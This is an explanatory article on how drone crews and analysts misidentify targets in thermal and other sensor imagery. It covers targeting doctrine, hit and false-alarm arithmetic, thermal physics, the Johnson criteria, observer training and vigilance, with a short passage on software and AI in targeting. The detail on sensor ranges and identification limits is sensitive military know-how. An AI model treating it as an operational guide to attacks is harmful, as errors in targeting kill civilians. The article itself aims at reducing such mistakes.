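# How people misread sensor imagery in targeting, and how automated target identification is checked

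## From sensor image to attack: the people, the steps and the terms

Targeting means choosing what to attack in war, and how. In modern armed forces, much of it relies on images from drones, aircraft and satellites. Aircrew and analysts decide what the images show and pass that judgement to someone with the authority to order an attack. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law, the law of war) distinguishes two ways civilians die in such attacks. Sometimes a commander expects to harm civilians near a military target and accepts that harm as not excessive. In other cases, the attackers have mistaken what they were looking at. Precise weapons do little to prevent deaths of the second kind, because the crew has aimed at the wrong people.

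In an ordinary case, a drone crew is following a vehicle along an unlit road at two in the morning. The thermal camera shows a pale oblong, brighter at the front where the engine is hot, with three or four smaller pale shapes in the back. A commander wants to know what it is. It could be a pickup full of fighters or a family driving to hospital. The camera shows only where the heat is, so the crew has to work out what the vehicle is and who is in it, perhaps within minutes.

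### The pictures and the people who look at them

A thermal camera produced that image. It records the infrared radiation that objects emit and reflect, and shows differences in apparent temperature as shades of grey, so it works in complete darkness. A daylight camera records visible light in colour. Imaging radar sends out microwave pulses and builds a picture from the echoes. It works at night and through cloud, but the picture is grainy and takes training to read. A satellite photograph is usually a still taken from several hundred kilometres up. It is useful for looking at buildings and comparing one date with another, but poorly suited to anything that moves, because the satellite soon passes out of view. Military drones commonly carry a daylight and a thermal camera in the same turret and transmit full-motion video, the continuous picture that a crew watches live.

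The pilot of a large American armed drone such as the MQ-9 Reaper flies the aircraft and releases the weapon, while a sensor operator in the next seat steers the camera and holds the laser on the target. Analysts at another base, sometimes on another continent, watch the same video and type what they see into a chat window. The commander, who has the authority to order the attack, has a legal adviser. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American armed forces' common doctrine on targeting, the adviser counsels the commander and staff on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the directives that set out when forces may fire. Those rules can be stricter than the law, and the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) gives political reasons for this, such as influencing world opinion or limiting escalation.

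The person with the best view of the screen often lacks the authority to attack, and the commander who has it may be acting on a typed sentence. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, authority to attack should go to whichever command post has the best information and can talk directly to the people operating the weapon. Commanders may delegate that authority to the aircrew, with criteria to meet before releasing a weapon. For certain sensitive targets, the authority stays above the joint force commander.

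### Deliberate targeting

An attack can follow either of two procedures. In deliberate targeting, staff plan it in advance from a target list. In dynamic targeting, forces attack something they have found or confirmed during an operation. The two procedures differ in timing, and the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting*, an older text, calls it a mistake to distinguish them by whether the target is a building or a vehicle. Air Force planners work on deliberate targets roughly 72 to 96 hours ahead, so a mobile launcher can be a deliberate target if they know about it soon enough.

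Outsiders know less about the current targeting procedure than about the published one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025, lists the current targeting publication among those that require a military access card. The detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), also has restricted distribution. The outline in the 2018 text still shows where somebody has to interpret an image.

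The targeting cycle has six phases. In the first, before anyone interprets an image, the commander sets objectives and the criteria for identifying targets, among other things.

Analysts do most of their reading of imagery in the next step, target development. They break a whole system, such as an enemy's air defences, into components like radar sites and airfields, and then into single facilities and the parts of them that matter. For each candidate target, they choose aimpoints and keep an electronic folder of intelligence, planning and legal information. A commander who sees a high risk that analysts have got a target's function wrong, or thinks it may also serve civilians, can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional, arguing that vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies, and the commander keeps the authority to attack even if the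 agencies express doubt. In the validation step that follows, a board or similar body checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Targets that pass go on a target list. Hospitals, schools and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list.

Staff then match weapons to the target and examine images again to estimate the harm to whatever surrounds it. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction on estimating that harm, *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), the first question is whether anyone has positively identified the target. In the fourth phase, the commander approves a prioritised list of targets and planners assign forces to them. Few people look at the images by this point, because targeting staff condense each target's folder into a short brief.

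People use images again in the fifth phase, planning and execution. Units check the coordinates they have received, and a crew may see the target through its own sensors. In the last phase, analysts examine new imagery to judge the damage.

If an analyst misreads a building during target development, the error may go uncaught, because much of the later work tests whether the weapon suits the target, what stands next to it, and whether the attack serves the plan. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported, mostly from unnamed sources and former officers, that reviewers look over American targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. This gives them a late chance to catch the error, but they are looking at a place that somebody has already labelled. *Target Development* (Aftergood, 2016) described a Pentagon manual on target development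 that includes a warning, in bold type, that carelessness at this stage can end in "negative strategic repercussions".

### Dynamic targeting

The vehicle on the night road is not on any target list, so the crew and its headquarters follow a shorter sequence, which the US military services call find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

1. Find. A sensor picks up something that meets the commander's criteria for a closer look. Staff can pursue it, hand it to the deliberate planners, keep watching, or discard it, and if it turns out to be a protected place they can enter it on the no-strike list. Somebody has already interpreted an image here, if only by deciding that this oblong deserved attention and the last one did not.
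2. Fix. The crew and analysts turn their sensors on the object to establish exactly where it is and what it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff place positive identification in this step, and it carries the heaviest load of interpretation.
3. Track. The crew keeps the vehicle in view. If it disappears under trees or into a town, they may have to fix it again and perhaps find it again, since the pickup that comes out need not be the one that went in.
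4. Target. Staff choose a weapon, check the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to bystanders, and obtain approval. They need the image for the surroundings.
5. Engage. Someone confirms that the target is hostile, a commander gives the order, and the crew fires. The crew is still watching the screen, and may be the only people who can notice a child.
6. Assess. Crew and analysts look at what the weapon did, and whether to attack again.

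Planned targets go through these steps too, but mostly to confirm decisions that staff made earlier. For an on-call target, planners prepare the attack in advance and forces carry it out when the target appears. Allies do not fully agree on when identification should happen. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy maintained that positive identification belongs in the execution phase only for dynamic targeting. On that reading, a crew arriving over a planned target relies on an identification that others made before takeoff.

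Dynamic targeting has the opposite problem, because its steps happen so close together. An armed drone can detect a vehicle, identify it, follow it, attack it and film the result without any other aircraft. The U.S. Air Force notes that the find and fix steps may then happen almost together, with much less coordination needed for approval. This is efficient, but it also means that the people who first thought the vehicle looked suspicious can be the ones who confirm the suspicion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour as in deliberate targeting, but accept that staff may know the target in less detail before they attack it. Air Force doctrine lists harm to non-combatants and friendly fire among the risks that commanders must weigh when time is short.

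### What it means to identify something

People in this field use several words for seeing, and they are not interchangeable.

- Detection means knowing that something is there.
- Recognition means knowing what class of thing it is, such as a truck.
- Identification means knowing the particular type, such as a T-72 tank, and engineers tie all three levels to how much detail the image holds across the object.
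- Positive identification is the military standard of reasonable certainty that the thing about to come under attack is a lawful target.
- Legal status is whether the law of war allows an attack on that person or object at that moment.

The fourth of these, positive identification, can be ambiguous because the Joint Chiefs of Staff also define it more narrowly, as identification based on observing and analysing a target's characteristics, such as its appearance, the signals it emits and whether it answers an electronic friend-or-foe query. In their sequence, this identification happens at the fix step, and legal review comes later, at the target step. When an operator reports positive identification ("PID"), a listener could therefore take it to mean either that the crew knows what the object is or that the crew may lawfully attack it. The difference hardly matters for a tank in a declared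 war, but a crew that correctly identifies a pickup may still not know whether it can lawfully attack it.

American doctrine has a related term, combat identification, which the Air Force divides into three levels. Crews and staff establish whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of platform it is, and then, when possible, its intent. The scheme suits aircraft, which have transponders, radar signatures and headings. It is harder to apply to the pickup on the night road. Crews can easily identify the type of vehicle, but a thermal camera does not measure allegiance or intent, which determine whether anyone may fire.

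### Hits, false alarms and where to draw the line

The observer, whether a person or software, will make two kinds of error, missing real targets and calling other things targets. Suppose 100 vehicles use the road in one night, 10 of them carry fighters, and the observer must call each vehicle a target or not. The base rate is the share of real targets among everything the observer looks at, here 10%. The hit rate is the share of real targets that the observer calls targets, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other vehicles that the observer calls targets. The decision threshold is how much evidence the observer requires before calling a vehicle a target. The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for people and software.

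| Threshold | Fighters' vehicles called targets (of 10) | Other vehicles called targets (of 90) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct "target" calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 | 9 | 70% | 10% | 7 of 16 |
| Low | 9 | 27 | 90% | 30% | 9 of 36 |

Both rows describe the same observer using the same screen. Lowering the threshold identifies two more of the fighters' vehicles but also wrongly flags 18 more innocent ones. Raising it again reverses both changes. No threshold eliminates both missed targets and false identifications. To reduce both at once, the observer needs a better picture, better training, or evidence from another source.

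With the high threshold, the observer correctly passes over nine out of ten innocent vehicles but is still wrong in more than half of the calls (last column), because innocent vehicles far outnumber those carrying fighters. If only one vehicle in the hundred carried fighters, the same observer would be right about once in fifteen calls. If fifty did, 35 calls out of 40 would be right. A hit rate quoted on its own is therefore close to useless. So is an accuracy figure from a test in which half the pictures showed tanks, if the observer will be working on a road where almost nothing is a tank.

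Where to put the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, which imagery alone cannot determine. The U.S. Air Force allows a commander to accept more risk to attack at once when a target gravely threatens the force or the mission. Lawyers face the same choice when they ask how certain an attacker must be. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue against treating that certainty as one particular threshold, as abstract discussions tend to do.

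### Where software comes in

Software now does some of the work at several of these points. Automated target recognition finds and classifies possible targets in sensor data, so a vehicle may already have a box drawn round it when a person first sees it. Decision-support systems combine many sources to rank candidate targets, which a person must then approve. Language models can summarise the documents that go into a target file. The best-known American system is Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir and descended from Project Maven, the Pentagon's artificial-intelligence programme. According to Albergotti, it can suggest targets and help staff decide how to strike them, including what fuel and munitions to use, and it uses models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. He also reported that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets,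 and much less for fixed sites that are already on a list. The arithmetic of the 100 vehicles still applies when software makes the first identification, but the volume grows. If software screens ten times as many vehicles at the same false-alarm rate, human reviewers have to check about ten times as many innocent ones.

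## What thermal and other sensors leave out of the picture

People and software both start from what the sensor recorded. A thermal camera records only how much infrared radiation arrives from each direction, so a feature of the scene that does not alter that radiation will be missing from the picture. Distance also reduces detail, because a target further away covers fewer pixels. Engineers have studied this effect since the 1950s and can quantify it.

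### How a thermal camera makes a picture

Everything gives off infrared radiation, and warmer things give off more. At ordinary outdoor temperatures, one extra degree adds only about 1.3% to an object's emission, so a thermal camera has to detect small differences in nearly uniform radiation. Military thermal cameras work at wavelengths of 3 to 5 or 8 to 12 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), which pass through air well.

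The material matters as well as the temperature. A surface's emissivity, a number between 0 and 1, is the radiation it emits as a share of what a perfect emitter would give off at the same temperature. An opaque surface reflects infrared to the extent that it fails to emit it. The radiation leaving a surface of emissivity *e* is therefore

*e* × (perfect emission at the surface's temperature) + (1 − *e*) × (radiation reaching it from the surroundings).

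Skin, soil, cloth and most paints have an emissivity of around 0.9 or higher, so a thermal camera mostly registers the heat they emit. Polished metal can be below 0.1 and mostly reflects heat from its surroundings, so a bare metal roof under a clear night sky may look much colder than it is. Engineers therefore call the temperature the camera shows the "apparent" temperature.

The electronics then turn the signal into shades of grey. In white-hot mode warmer areas look lighter, in black-hot mode they look darker, and the operator can switch between the two without changing the data. Neither mode has a fixed scale, because the camera adjusts to the range of temperatures in view. A pale shape in white-hot mode is apparently warmer than its surroundings, but it may not be hot. The same person may look pale against cold ground and dark against a sun-baked wall.

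### What disappears, and when

In a thermal image, a red car and a white car at the same temperature look alike. Painted markings usually vanish too, because after dark the paint and the metal under it settle at nearly the same temperature, and most paints emit infrared about equally well. This reportedly happened with the roof markings of the World Central Kitchen aid convoy that Israeli drones struck in Gaza in April 2024. By day, dark lettering may absorb more sun than a pale background and show up faintly. Print on a jacket behaves the same way. A face becomes a pattern of warmer and cooler patches with no skin tone or eye colour, and from a distant drone even the patches merge. Ordinary window glass blocks most of the radiation that thermal cameras use, so a closed car window shows the temperature of the glass, not the people behind it.

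A thermal image can leave out whole parts of a vehicle. *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001) gives the example of a 2.5-ton truck whose canvas cover is at air temperature. The canvas is obvious in a daylight picture but has no contrast in infrared, so the truck seems to have a different shape.

The objects visible in a thermal image change by the hour. *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric* (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004), a report from the US Army's night-vision laboratory, includes thermal images of the same tank hot and cold. After a drive, the tank stands out because its engine and road wheels are hot. Once it has cooled, the operator has to turn up the gain to see it, which also amplifies the detector's noise, and in the worst image the noise hides the tank. Sun, rain and wind change the background too.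 Ground, walls and metal warm and cool at different rates, so at some point after sunrise, and again after sunset, an object may match the ground behind it and fade from view.

A target can be as hard to see against a hot background as it is when its engine is cold. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs also show two images with the same target, in the same position and at the same contrast. Only the surrounding objects differ, yet the target is easy to find in one image and hard to find in the other. They put the effect of such clutter at up to a factor of four in range, and very few features of a camera's design have as large an effect.

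Air weakens whatever contrast is left. *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) models the chance of recognising a target using its temperature difference from the background, its height, its range and the atmosphere's absorption. The apparent temperature difference shrinks exponentially with distance. In an invented example, a person five degrees warmer than the ground, seen through air that absorbs at a rate of 0.2 per kilometre, looks 1.8 degrees warmer from 5 km and 0.7 degrees warmer from 10 km. Fine detail needs more contrast than coarse shapes do, so on a hazy night the crew may still see that something is there when they can no longer see enough detail to identify it.

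### Johnson's criteria

In the 1950s John Johnson, a scientist at the same Army laboratory, looked for a way to predict how well soldiers would see through a given device. Thermal imagers did not yet exist, so his observers viewed scale models of military vehicles through image intensifiers, which amplify faint light. He increased the range until they could barely perform a task, such as naming the type of tank. Then he put a pattern of bars in the same view and found the finest bars they could still separate. His measure was the number of these bar-and-gap pairs, called line pairs or cycles, that would fit across the target's critical dimension. This is usually the smallest dimension, which is the height of a vehicle or the width of a standing person.

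To succeed half the time, observers needed about 1 cycle for detection, 4 for recognition and 6.4 for identification. Johnson gave margins of roughly 20 to 25% on each figure. According to Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, he offered the figures as a rough simplification, and nobody at first expected them to be used outside his branch of the Army. Their use spread, and *Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue* (2023) still uses his method to estimate the chance of spotting a person in the water from the air.

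In a digital camera, one cycle takes at least two pixels, one for the bar and one for the gap. This gives a simple formula:

cycles = size / (2 × angle per pixel × range)

The table gives the greatest range at which a person spans enough pixels for each task, assuming each pixel of a drone's camera covers 20 microradians, or 2 cm at 1 km. The first set of ranges is for a person 0.75 m across, and the second is for 0.5 m, the figure in the sea-rescue study, which is close to shoulder width.

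| Task | Cycles for 50% success | Range, person 0.75 m across | Range, person 0.5 m across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 18.75 km | 12.5 km |
| Recognition | 4 | 4.7 km | 3.1 km |
| Identification | 6.4 | 2.9 km | 2.0 km |

At 18.75 km the person is two pixels wide. At 2.9 km the person is about 13 pixels wide, and a hand-held object 0.1 m across covers 0.85 of a cycle, or less than two pixels. Identification in this sense still means identifying the type of object, and 13 pixels across the shoulders are too few to establish who a person is.

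These ranges are optimistic because the formula leaves out lens blur, haze, weak contrast and camera shake. It also leaves out the target's movement, which tends to help the observer. Sjaardema and colleagues report that modellers traditionally assume a moving target needs about two-thirds as many cycles as a stationary one.

### Why 50% is no standard for attack

The Army used these models to compare designs and choose between contractors, and the halfway point of the curve was enough for that. Sjaardema and colleagues give the formula for the rest of the curve. If *r* is the number of cycles on the target divided by the number needed for 50% success, then

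probability of success = *r*^E / (1 + *r*^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7*r*.

Observers succeed about 11% of the time with half the required cycles. They need 1.75 times the required number to succeed 90% of the time (Leachtenauer, 2003, *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited*). Requiring 90% success reduces the identification range of the camera in the table from 2.9 km to 1.7 km.

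Even the 50% figure overstates how well observers identify targets, because it includes lucky guesses. An observer choosing at random between tank, truck and armoured personnel carrier will be right a third of the time. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs point out that the researchers who developed the older criteria did not subtract these guesses. When Vollmerhausen and Jacobs subtract them, the requirement for this task rises from 3 cycles, the figure in later Army models, to 5.4.

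The curves also count only hits, not false alarms. Ratches and colleagues report that observers in the Army's field trials were told to respond only when they were very confident, which kept false alarms extremely low. A crew searching a road instead scans in a wide view, zooms in on anything interesting and usually finds that it is not a target. In the laboratory's search experiments, with a good camera and plenty of targets, observers typically switched views three times before they found one. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs therefore warn that the very low number of cycles for detection comes with a high rate of false alarms.

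The range at which a camera can identify a T-72 depends on what else the vehicle might be. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had Soviet-built T-72 tanks, while Egypt, on the American side, owned both American M60s and Soviet T-62s. A gunner could tell a T-72 from an M60 at a much greater range than from a T-62, which looks similar. The models that predict identification range average over a set of vehicles and a group of observers, so they don't give a probability for one particular vehicle. For a pickup on a road at night, the likely alternative to a fighter's pickup is a farmer's, and the two may look the same in infrared at any range.

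Getting closer does not remove all the errors either. In the laboratory's experiments, the average score of twenty or so trained observers levelled off at about 90% correct, even on clear images at short range. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs could not link these errors to image quality, training or apparent motivation, and did not know whether they also occur in the field.

### The models that replaced Johnson's

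By 1990 the Army had a revised model called ACQUIRE, which used the square root of the target's visible area instead of its smallest dimension and set the three figures at 0.75, 3 and 6 cycles. It kept Johnson's central assumption that a camera's performance depends on the finest bars an observer can see through it. Two cameras with the same limit would score the same even if one showed larger shapes much more clearly, and the measure could not predict the benefit of digital sharpening.

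The model that Vollmerhausen and Jacobs put in its place adds up how well the observer can see at every level of detail:

TTP = ∫ √(C / CTF(*f*)) d*f*

Here *f* is the fineness of detail, C is the target's contrast when it reaches the camera, and CTF(*f*) is the faintest contrast that a person can see through that camera at that fineness. The sum covers every *f* at which C exceeds CTF(*f*). Because of the square root, contrast far above that threshold adds relatively little. Range is proportional to TTP, as it was to Johnson's limit. The new measure did better in the laboratory's tests, especially for digital cameras, but researchers still have to measure the difficulty of each task in an experiment with people.

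### Infrared against visible light

Johnson's figures came from amplified visible light, and targets are harder to identify in infrared. Leachtenauer re-examined an experiment in which nine observers identified twelve military vehicles in both kinds of image, at eight angles and increasing levels of blur. The observers needed 7.5 cycles to be right half the time in visible light and 11.5 in infrared. The Army's models at the time assumed 6, so a planner using them would have overestimated the infrared range by a factor of nearly two. An earlier infrared experiment on the same vehicles gave 8.9 cycles, which suggests that these numbers vary considerably between studies.

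Observers mostly confused vehicles that look alike. They often confused the American M109 howitzer with the Soviet 2S3, and the T-55, T-62 and T-72 with each other, but hardly ever mixed up some other pairs. They identified the T-62 well in visible light and poorly in infrared. With visible images, they made 65 errors in 432 attempts when they saw the vehicle from the side and 180 in 432 when they saw it from the front or rear, where its outline is also smaller. Individual observers' scores differed by as much as 25 percentage points.

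An infrared picture can look much like a photograph and still be hard to read. Short-wave infrared cameras record reflected light, often from a lamp or laser on the aircraft. In *Probability of identification comparison for targets in the visible, illuminated shortwave infrared, and long-wave infrared*, O'Connor, Corbin and Tomkinson (2005) trained one group of observers on thermal images of twelve targets and another on visible ones. Both groups then did worse on short-wave images than on the type the other group had trained on. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs call thermal imagery very difficult for untrained people to interpret.

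### What a person is holding

The engineers who built these models were mainly concerned with tanks, but a drone crew is more often trying to work out whether somebody is carrying a rifle. In *Probability of identification of small hand-held objects for electro-optic forward-looking infrared systems*, Moyer, Hixson and colleagues (2006) tested twelve objects that people hold or use in one hand, some harmless and some potentially lethal. Working at the Army's laboratory, they recorded each object from twelve angles in visible light and two infrared bands, then degraded the images to measure how many cycles observers needed to identify the objects 50% of the time. A second experiment simulated greater distances to check the ranges that the Army's models predicted from those measurements.

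*Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects* (Adomeit, 2012) redefines Johnson's three levels for objects a person is holding. Detection means seeing that the person is carrying something. Recognition means telling whether it is a short-, medium- or long-range weapon or civilian equipment. Identification means naming it, for example as an AK-47 or a shovel. Seventeen observers looked at infrared images of a person holding thirteen different objects in front of the chest. From the results, Adomeit proposed 2.5, 3.5 and 5 cycles for the three tasks, on a standard object 0.24 m across and one degree warmer or cooler than its background.

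For the camera with 20 microradians per pixel, those figures correspond to 2.4 km, 1.7 km and 1.2 km. At 2.9 km, the distance given in the table for "identification" of a person, the operator would often be unable to tell whether that person was carrying anything. Adomeit called his values preliminary, and they come from a favourable pose. He had yet to test other angles, other ways of carrying an object, or movement. He also treated a weapon as only one clue to whether someone is a friend or an enemy, and he saw no direct way to tell in the kind of conflict he had in mind.

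### What video adds and loses

Video shows movement, which a still picture cannot, but a more detailed view covers less ground. If the camera in the example has 640 by 480 pixels, its picture at 2.9 km covers an area less than 40 m wide and 30 m high. A car at 50 km/h crosses it in under three seconds, and a child outside the frame does not appear on the screen. Zooming out by a factor of four widens the view to 150 m, but the person then covers only 1.6 cycles, which is enough for detection and well short of recognition.

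The angle of view can also make identification harder. From directly overhead, a standing person appears as a head and shoulders, an upright rifle appears as a dot, and vehicles lose their side profile. In an older experiment that Leachtenauer describes, observers looking straight down needed about 30 scan lines across a tank, and at least 45 across trucks and engineering vehicles, to get more than nine in ten right. They had to rely on detail inside the outline, whereas observers in other studies could rely largely on the outline itself.

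Before the video reaches the crew, software compresses it to fit the radio link. Compression discards fine detail, and Sjaardema and colleagues report that researchers have modelled part of its effect as extra blur. The link also adds delay. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second to travel from the aircraft to the ground, and an instruction to turn the camera takes just as long to travel back. Encoding and further relays add to the delay. For every second of delay, the car at 50 km/h is 14 m further along the road than it appears.

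Better equipment eases several of these limits. Halving the angle that each pixel covers doubles every range in the table, if the lens and the air allow it, and a detector with more pixels keeps the view from narrowing. Combining sensors also helps. In *Perceptual Ability with Real-World Nighttime Scenes*, people did better with an artificially coloured blend of low-light and thermal images than with either alone. The colours help people tell objects apart, but software assigns them, so they may not match the real colour of a car or a coat. Processing the image afterwards is less reliable. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which software that boosted contrast did not significantly improve recognition, possibly because the camera had never resolved the critical features.

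## How trained observers learn to read thermal images, and what they learn instead

Someone looking through a thermal sight for the first time sees pale and dark patches, and has to learn which patches go with which vehicle. The US Army gave its anti-tank crews thermal sights in the 1970s but no material to teach them this. In *CVIPlus*, Dyer and O'Kane partly blame poor training for the night incidents of the 1991 Gulf War in which American troops fired on their own side. The Army developed the computer program CVIPlus to fill this training gap.

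### Reading a vehicle by its heat

A vehicle's thermal signature is its pattern of hot and cool parts. Much of this pattern comes from the engine and exhaust. Friction heats the wheels or tracks and the suspension, and the turret and hull have their own warm and cool spots. The M1 Abrams, the main American tank, has its engine at the back and blows hot exhaust out of the rear. The M2 Bradley, an American infantry fighting vehicle, has its engine at the front. An observer who knows this may be able to tell the two apart even when their outlines are blurred, provided the engines have been running.

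A vehicle's thermal signature changes with use and weather. In daytime, the sun warms the turret, so its shape stands out more, while parts of the suspension often look cooler than they do at night. The CVIPlus pictures show little of how use changes the signature, because crews ran every vehicle for 20 minutes and left the engine idling while a camera recorded it from 400 m. The developers then adjusted each picture to make the hot spots visible.

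Dyer and O'Kane tried the program on groups of 24, 35 and 67 soldiers, training each group on six or eight of the program's 14 vehicles. The figures below are from the two larger groups and show how much the scores depended on the view.

| Difference between the images | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Angle, in the first practice exercise | Side, 83% correct | Front or rear, 60% |
| Time of day, in black-hot mode after practice on white-hot night images | Night, 88% | Day, 79% |
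| Distance, after practice at the other distance | Near, 85% | Far, 71% |

In the daytime images, the hot spots were in different places and the shades were reversed, which probably explains the lower score. The soldiers still found front and rear views difficult after training on them.

### Vehicles that look alike

*An Account of Object Identification Confusions* (O'Kane, Biederman and colleagues, 1997) describes two experiments in which trained military observers tried to identify vehicles in thermal images at various distances, angles and levels of noise. The researchers, without knowing which mistakes the observers had made, also drew up trees that sorted the vehicles by their detectable parts, with vehicles closer together when fewer parts distinguished them. The closer two vehicles were on a tree, the more often observers confused them.

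*Perceptibility of Military Vehicle Silhouettes* (Birkmire, Karsh and colleagues, 1991) reached a similar result without thermal images. The researchers showed 32 soldiers the outlines of eight vehicles under varying amounts of visual noise. How easily the soldiers identified a vehicle depended largely on how many features it shared with the other seven. The researchers left out ten other soldiers who could not learn the eight names.

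In Dyer and O'Kane's experiments, soldiers sometimes confused American vehicles with Soviet ones. They mixed up the Abrams with the T-72, and the American LAV with the Soviet BTR, both wheeled troop carriers, when viewing them from the front or rear. They mistook the front of a BMP, a Soviet infantry fighting vehicle, for a T-72 or a Bradley. At long range they identified the Abrams and the Bradley more than 80% of the time but the BMP only 53% of the time. Dyer and O'Kane suggest that the Soviet-designed vehicles were harder to tell apart because they are low, relatively cool and similar from the front and rear.

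A soldier's score also depends on which other vehicles are in the test. In the first experiment, soldiers practised on vehicles in groups of two and three until they got at least 79% right in the pairs and 85% in the groups of three. When the test included all eight vehicles, scores fell to between 44% for the ZSU 23-4, a Soviet anti-aircraft vehicle, and 78% for the Abrams. The soldiers had learned to tell each vehicle from one or two others, which is easier than recognising it among many.

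### Passing the test on the background

A soldier can also pass by learning cues in the background of the images. Graybeal, Monfort and Harkrider, of the Army's night-vision laboratory, studied ten soldiers who trained on thermal images of 12 vehicles. All ten passed the assessment, but they averaged 54% on a test of where the vehicles' hot spots are, and 80% said the backgrounds had helped them.

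Thermal images of real vehicles are expensive because someone has to bring each vehicle to a site and record it from every side, so a training set may contain few different scenes. If the T-72 always appears in front of the same line of trees, a learner who notices the trees can use them to answer correctly and has no reason to look for the exhaust. The same trick works in an assessment that uses pictures from the same site. In another country, without those trees, the learner has few cues for identifying the tank. Image-recognition software can learn backgrounds in the same way.

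The study is too small to show how common the problem is. If eight soldiers in a random sample of ten rely on backgrounds, the true share among all soldiers could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The study also had no control group of untrained soldiers taking the same hot-spot test, so the 54% could reflect a good deal of learning or hardly any. And people can recognise things without being able to explain how. When Birkmire and colleagues recorded soldiers' eye movements, they found no systematic match between the features the soldiers said they used and where they looked. Some of Graybeal's soldiers may therefore have thought they relied on backgrounds when they didn't, and others may have relied on them without noticing.

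Even so, the pass mark is weak evidence of skill in a new place, because a soldier who recognizes a vehicle by the trees behind it gets the same mark as one who recognizes it by its exhaust. An assessment with unfamiliar backgrounds would tell them apart. Graybeal and colleagues propose adding synthetic thermal images to the training. *Visible and thermal spectrum synthetic image generation with DIRSIG and MuSES* (May, Maurer and Sanders, 2017) describes a way of doing this for ROC-V, an Army package that trains soldiers to identify vehicles and combatants. The stated aim was to produce training images at much lower cost. Synthetic images could also show each vehicle against many backgrounds, so that soldiers could not identify it by its background.

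### Long watches

An observer who has learned the right cues still gets worse over a long watch. During the Second World War, radar operators' performance declined with time at the screen, and the Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a plain dial in even steps and report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. A break after the first half-hour restored their accuracy.

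Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It typically sets in within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the loss in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. Harder tasks bring it on sooner, and *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* cites work in which it began after five minutes. The loss is also greater when the signals are short, such as when a crew is watching a compound and a person crosses the gap between two buildings.

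This research began with military radar operators. Drone video contains more to look at than Mackworth's dial, so his figures may not apply to it exactly. They still give a commander good reason to ask how long the person making an identification has been watching.

### Rare targets

Observers also miss more targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a session. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes the experiments on this effect from vigilance experiments, in which the signal appears only briefly. In rare-target experiments, the image stays on the screen until the observer chooses to move on, as it does for an analyst going through satellite photographs.

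*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. In other laboratory work, untrained observers have missed 40% or more of targets when 10% or fewer of the images contained one.

When targets become rare, people look at fewer of the objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on X-rayed baggage. They also demand more evidence before they call something a target, so hits and false alarms both fall, as they did for the high-threshold observer on the road with 100 vehicles. The reverse happens when targets are common. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*,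 which concerns searches for explosive hazards, describes observers as starting closer to the answer "target" before they weigh the evidence.

Experience does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists and American airport screeners among those who show it, and drivers are more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare. Drone crews and imagery analysts do similar work, so it is plausible that they show it too, but this is an extrapolation. Miss rates from a hospital or an airport are not estimates for a targeting cell.

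If the effect carries over, its consequences depend on what is rare. On a road where hardly any vehicles carry fighters, observers would miss more of the fighters and wrongly flag fewer farmers. But the rare thing may also be a reason not to fire, such as a child walking into the picture, which an observer who stops looking early would also miss.

Researchers have found it hard to reduce observers' tendency to miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven measures, including slowing people down and having two people search together, and that only one raised the detection of rare targets. In that measure, they inserted short bursts of images in which targets were common and told observers whether each answer was right. The bursts also increased false alarms, and a false alarm in targeting can lead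 to an attack on the wrong people. More recent experiments have reduced the tendency to miss rare targets with false feedback and intrinsic motivation.

### What training improves

Soldiers who practise on thermal images get better at identifying the vehicles they practise on. Across Dyer and O'Kane's three experiments, thermal scores rose by an average of 34% for those vehicles and 6% for the rest of the 14 vehicles. The small gain on the others makes it unlikely that the soldiers improved only because they had become used to the test. In the second and third experiments, their time per thermal image also fell from 15 seconds to 7.7.

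O'Kane and O'Connor (1998), in *Strategy for combat vehicle thermal recognition training*, report an experiment with 109 soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas. Their software taught the shapes and positions of the vehicles' heat sources, mainly engines and exhausts. They describe the improvement in vehicle recognition as significant.

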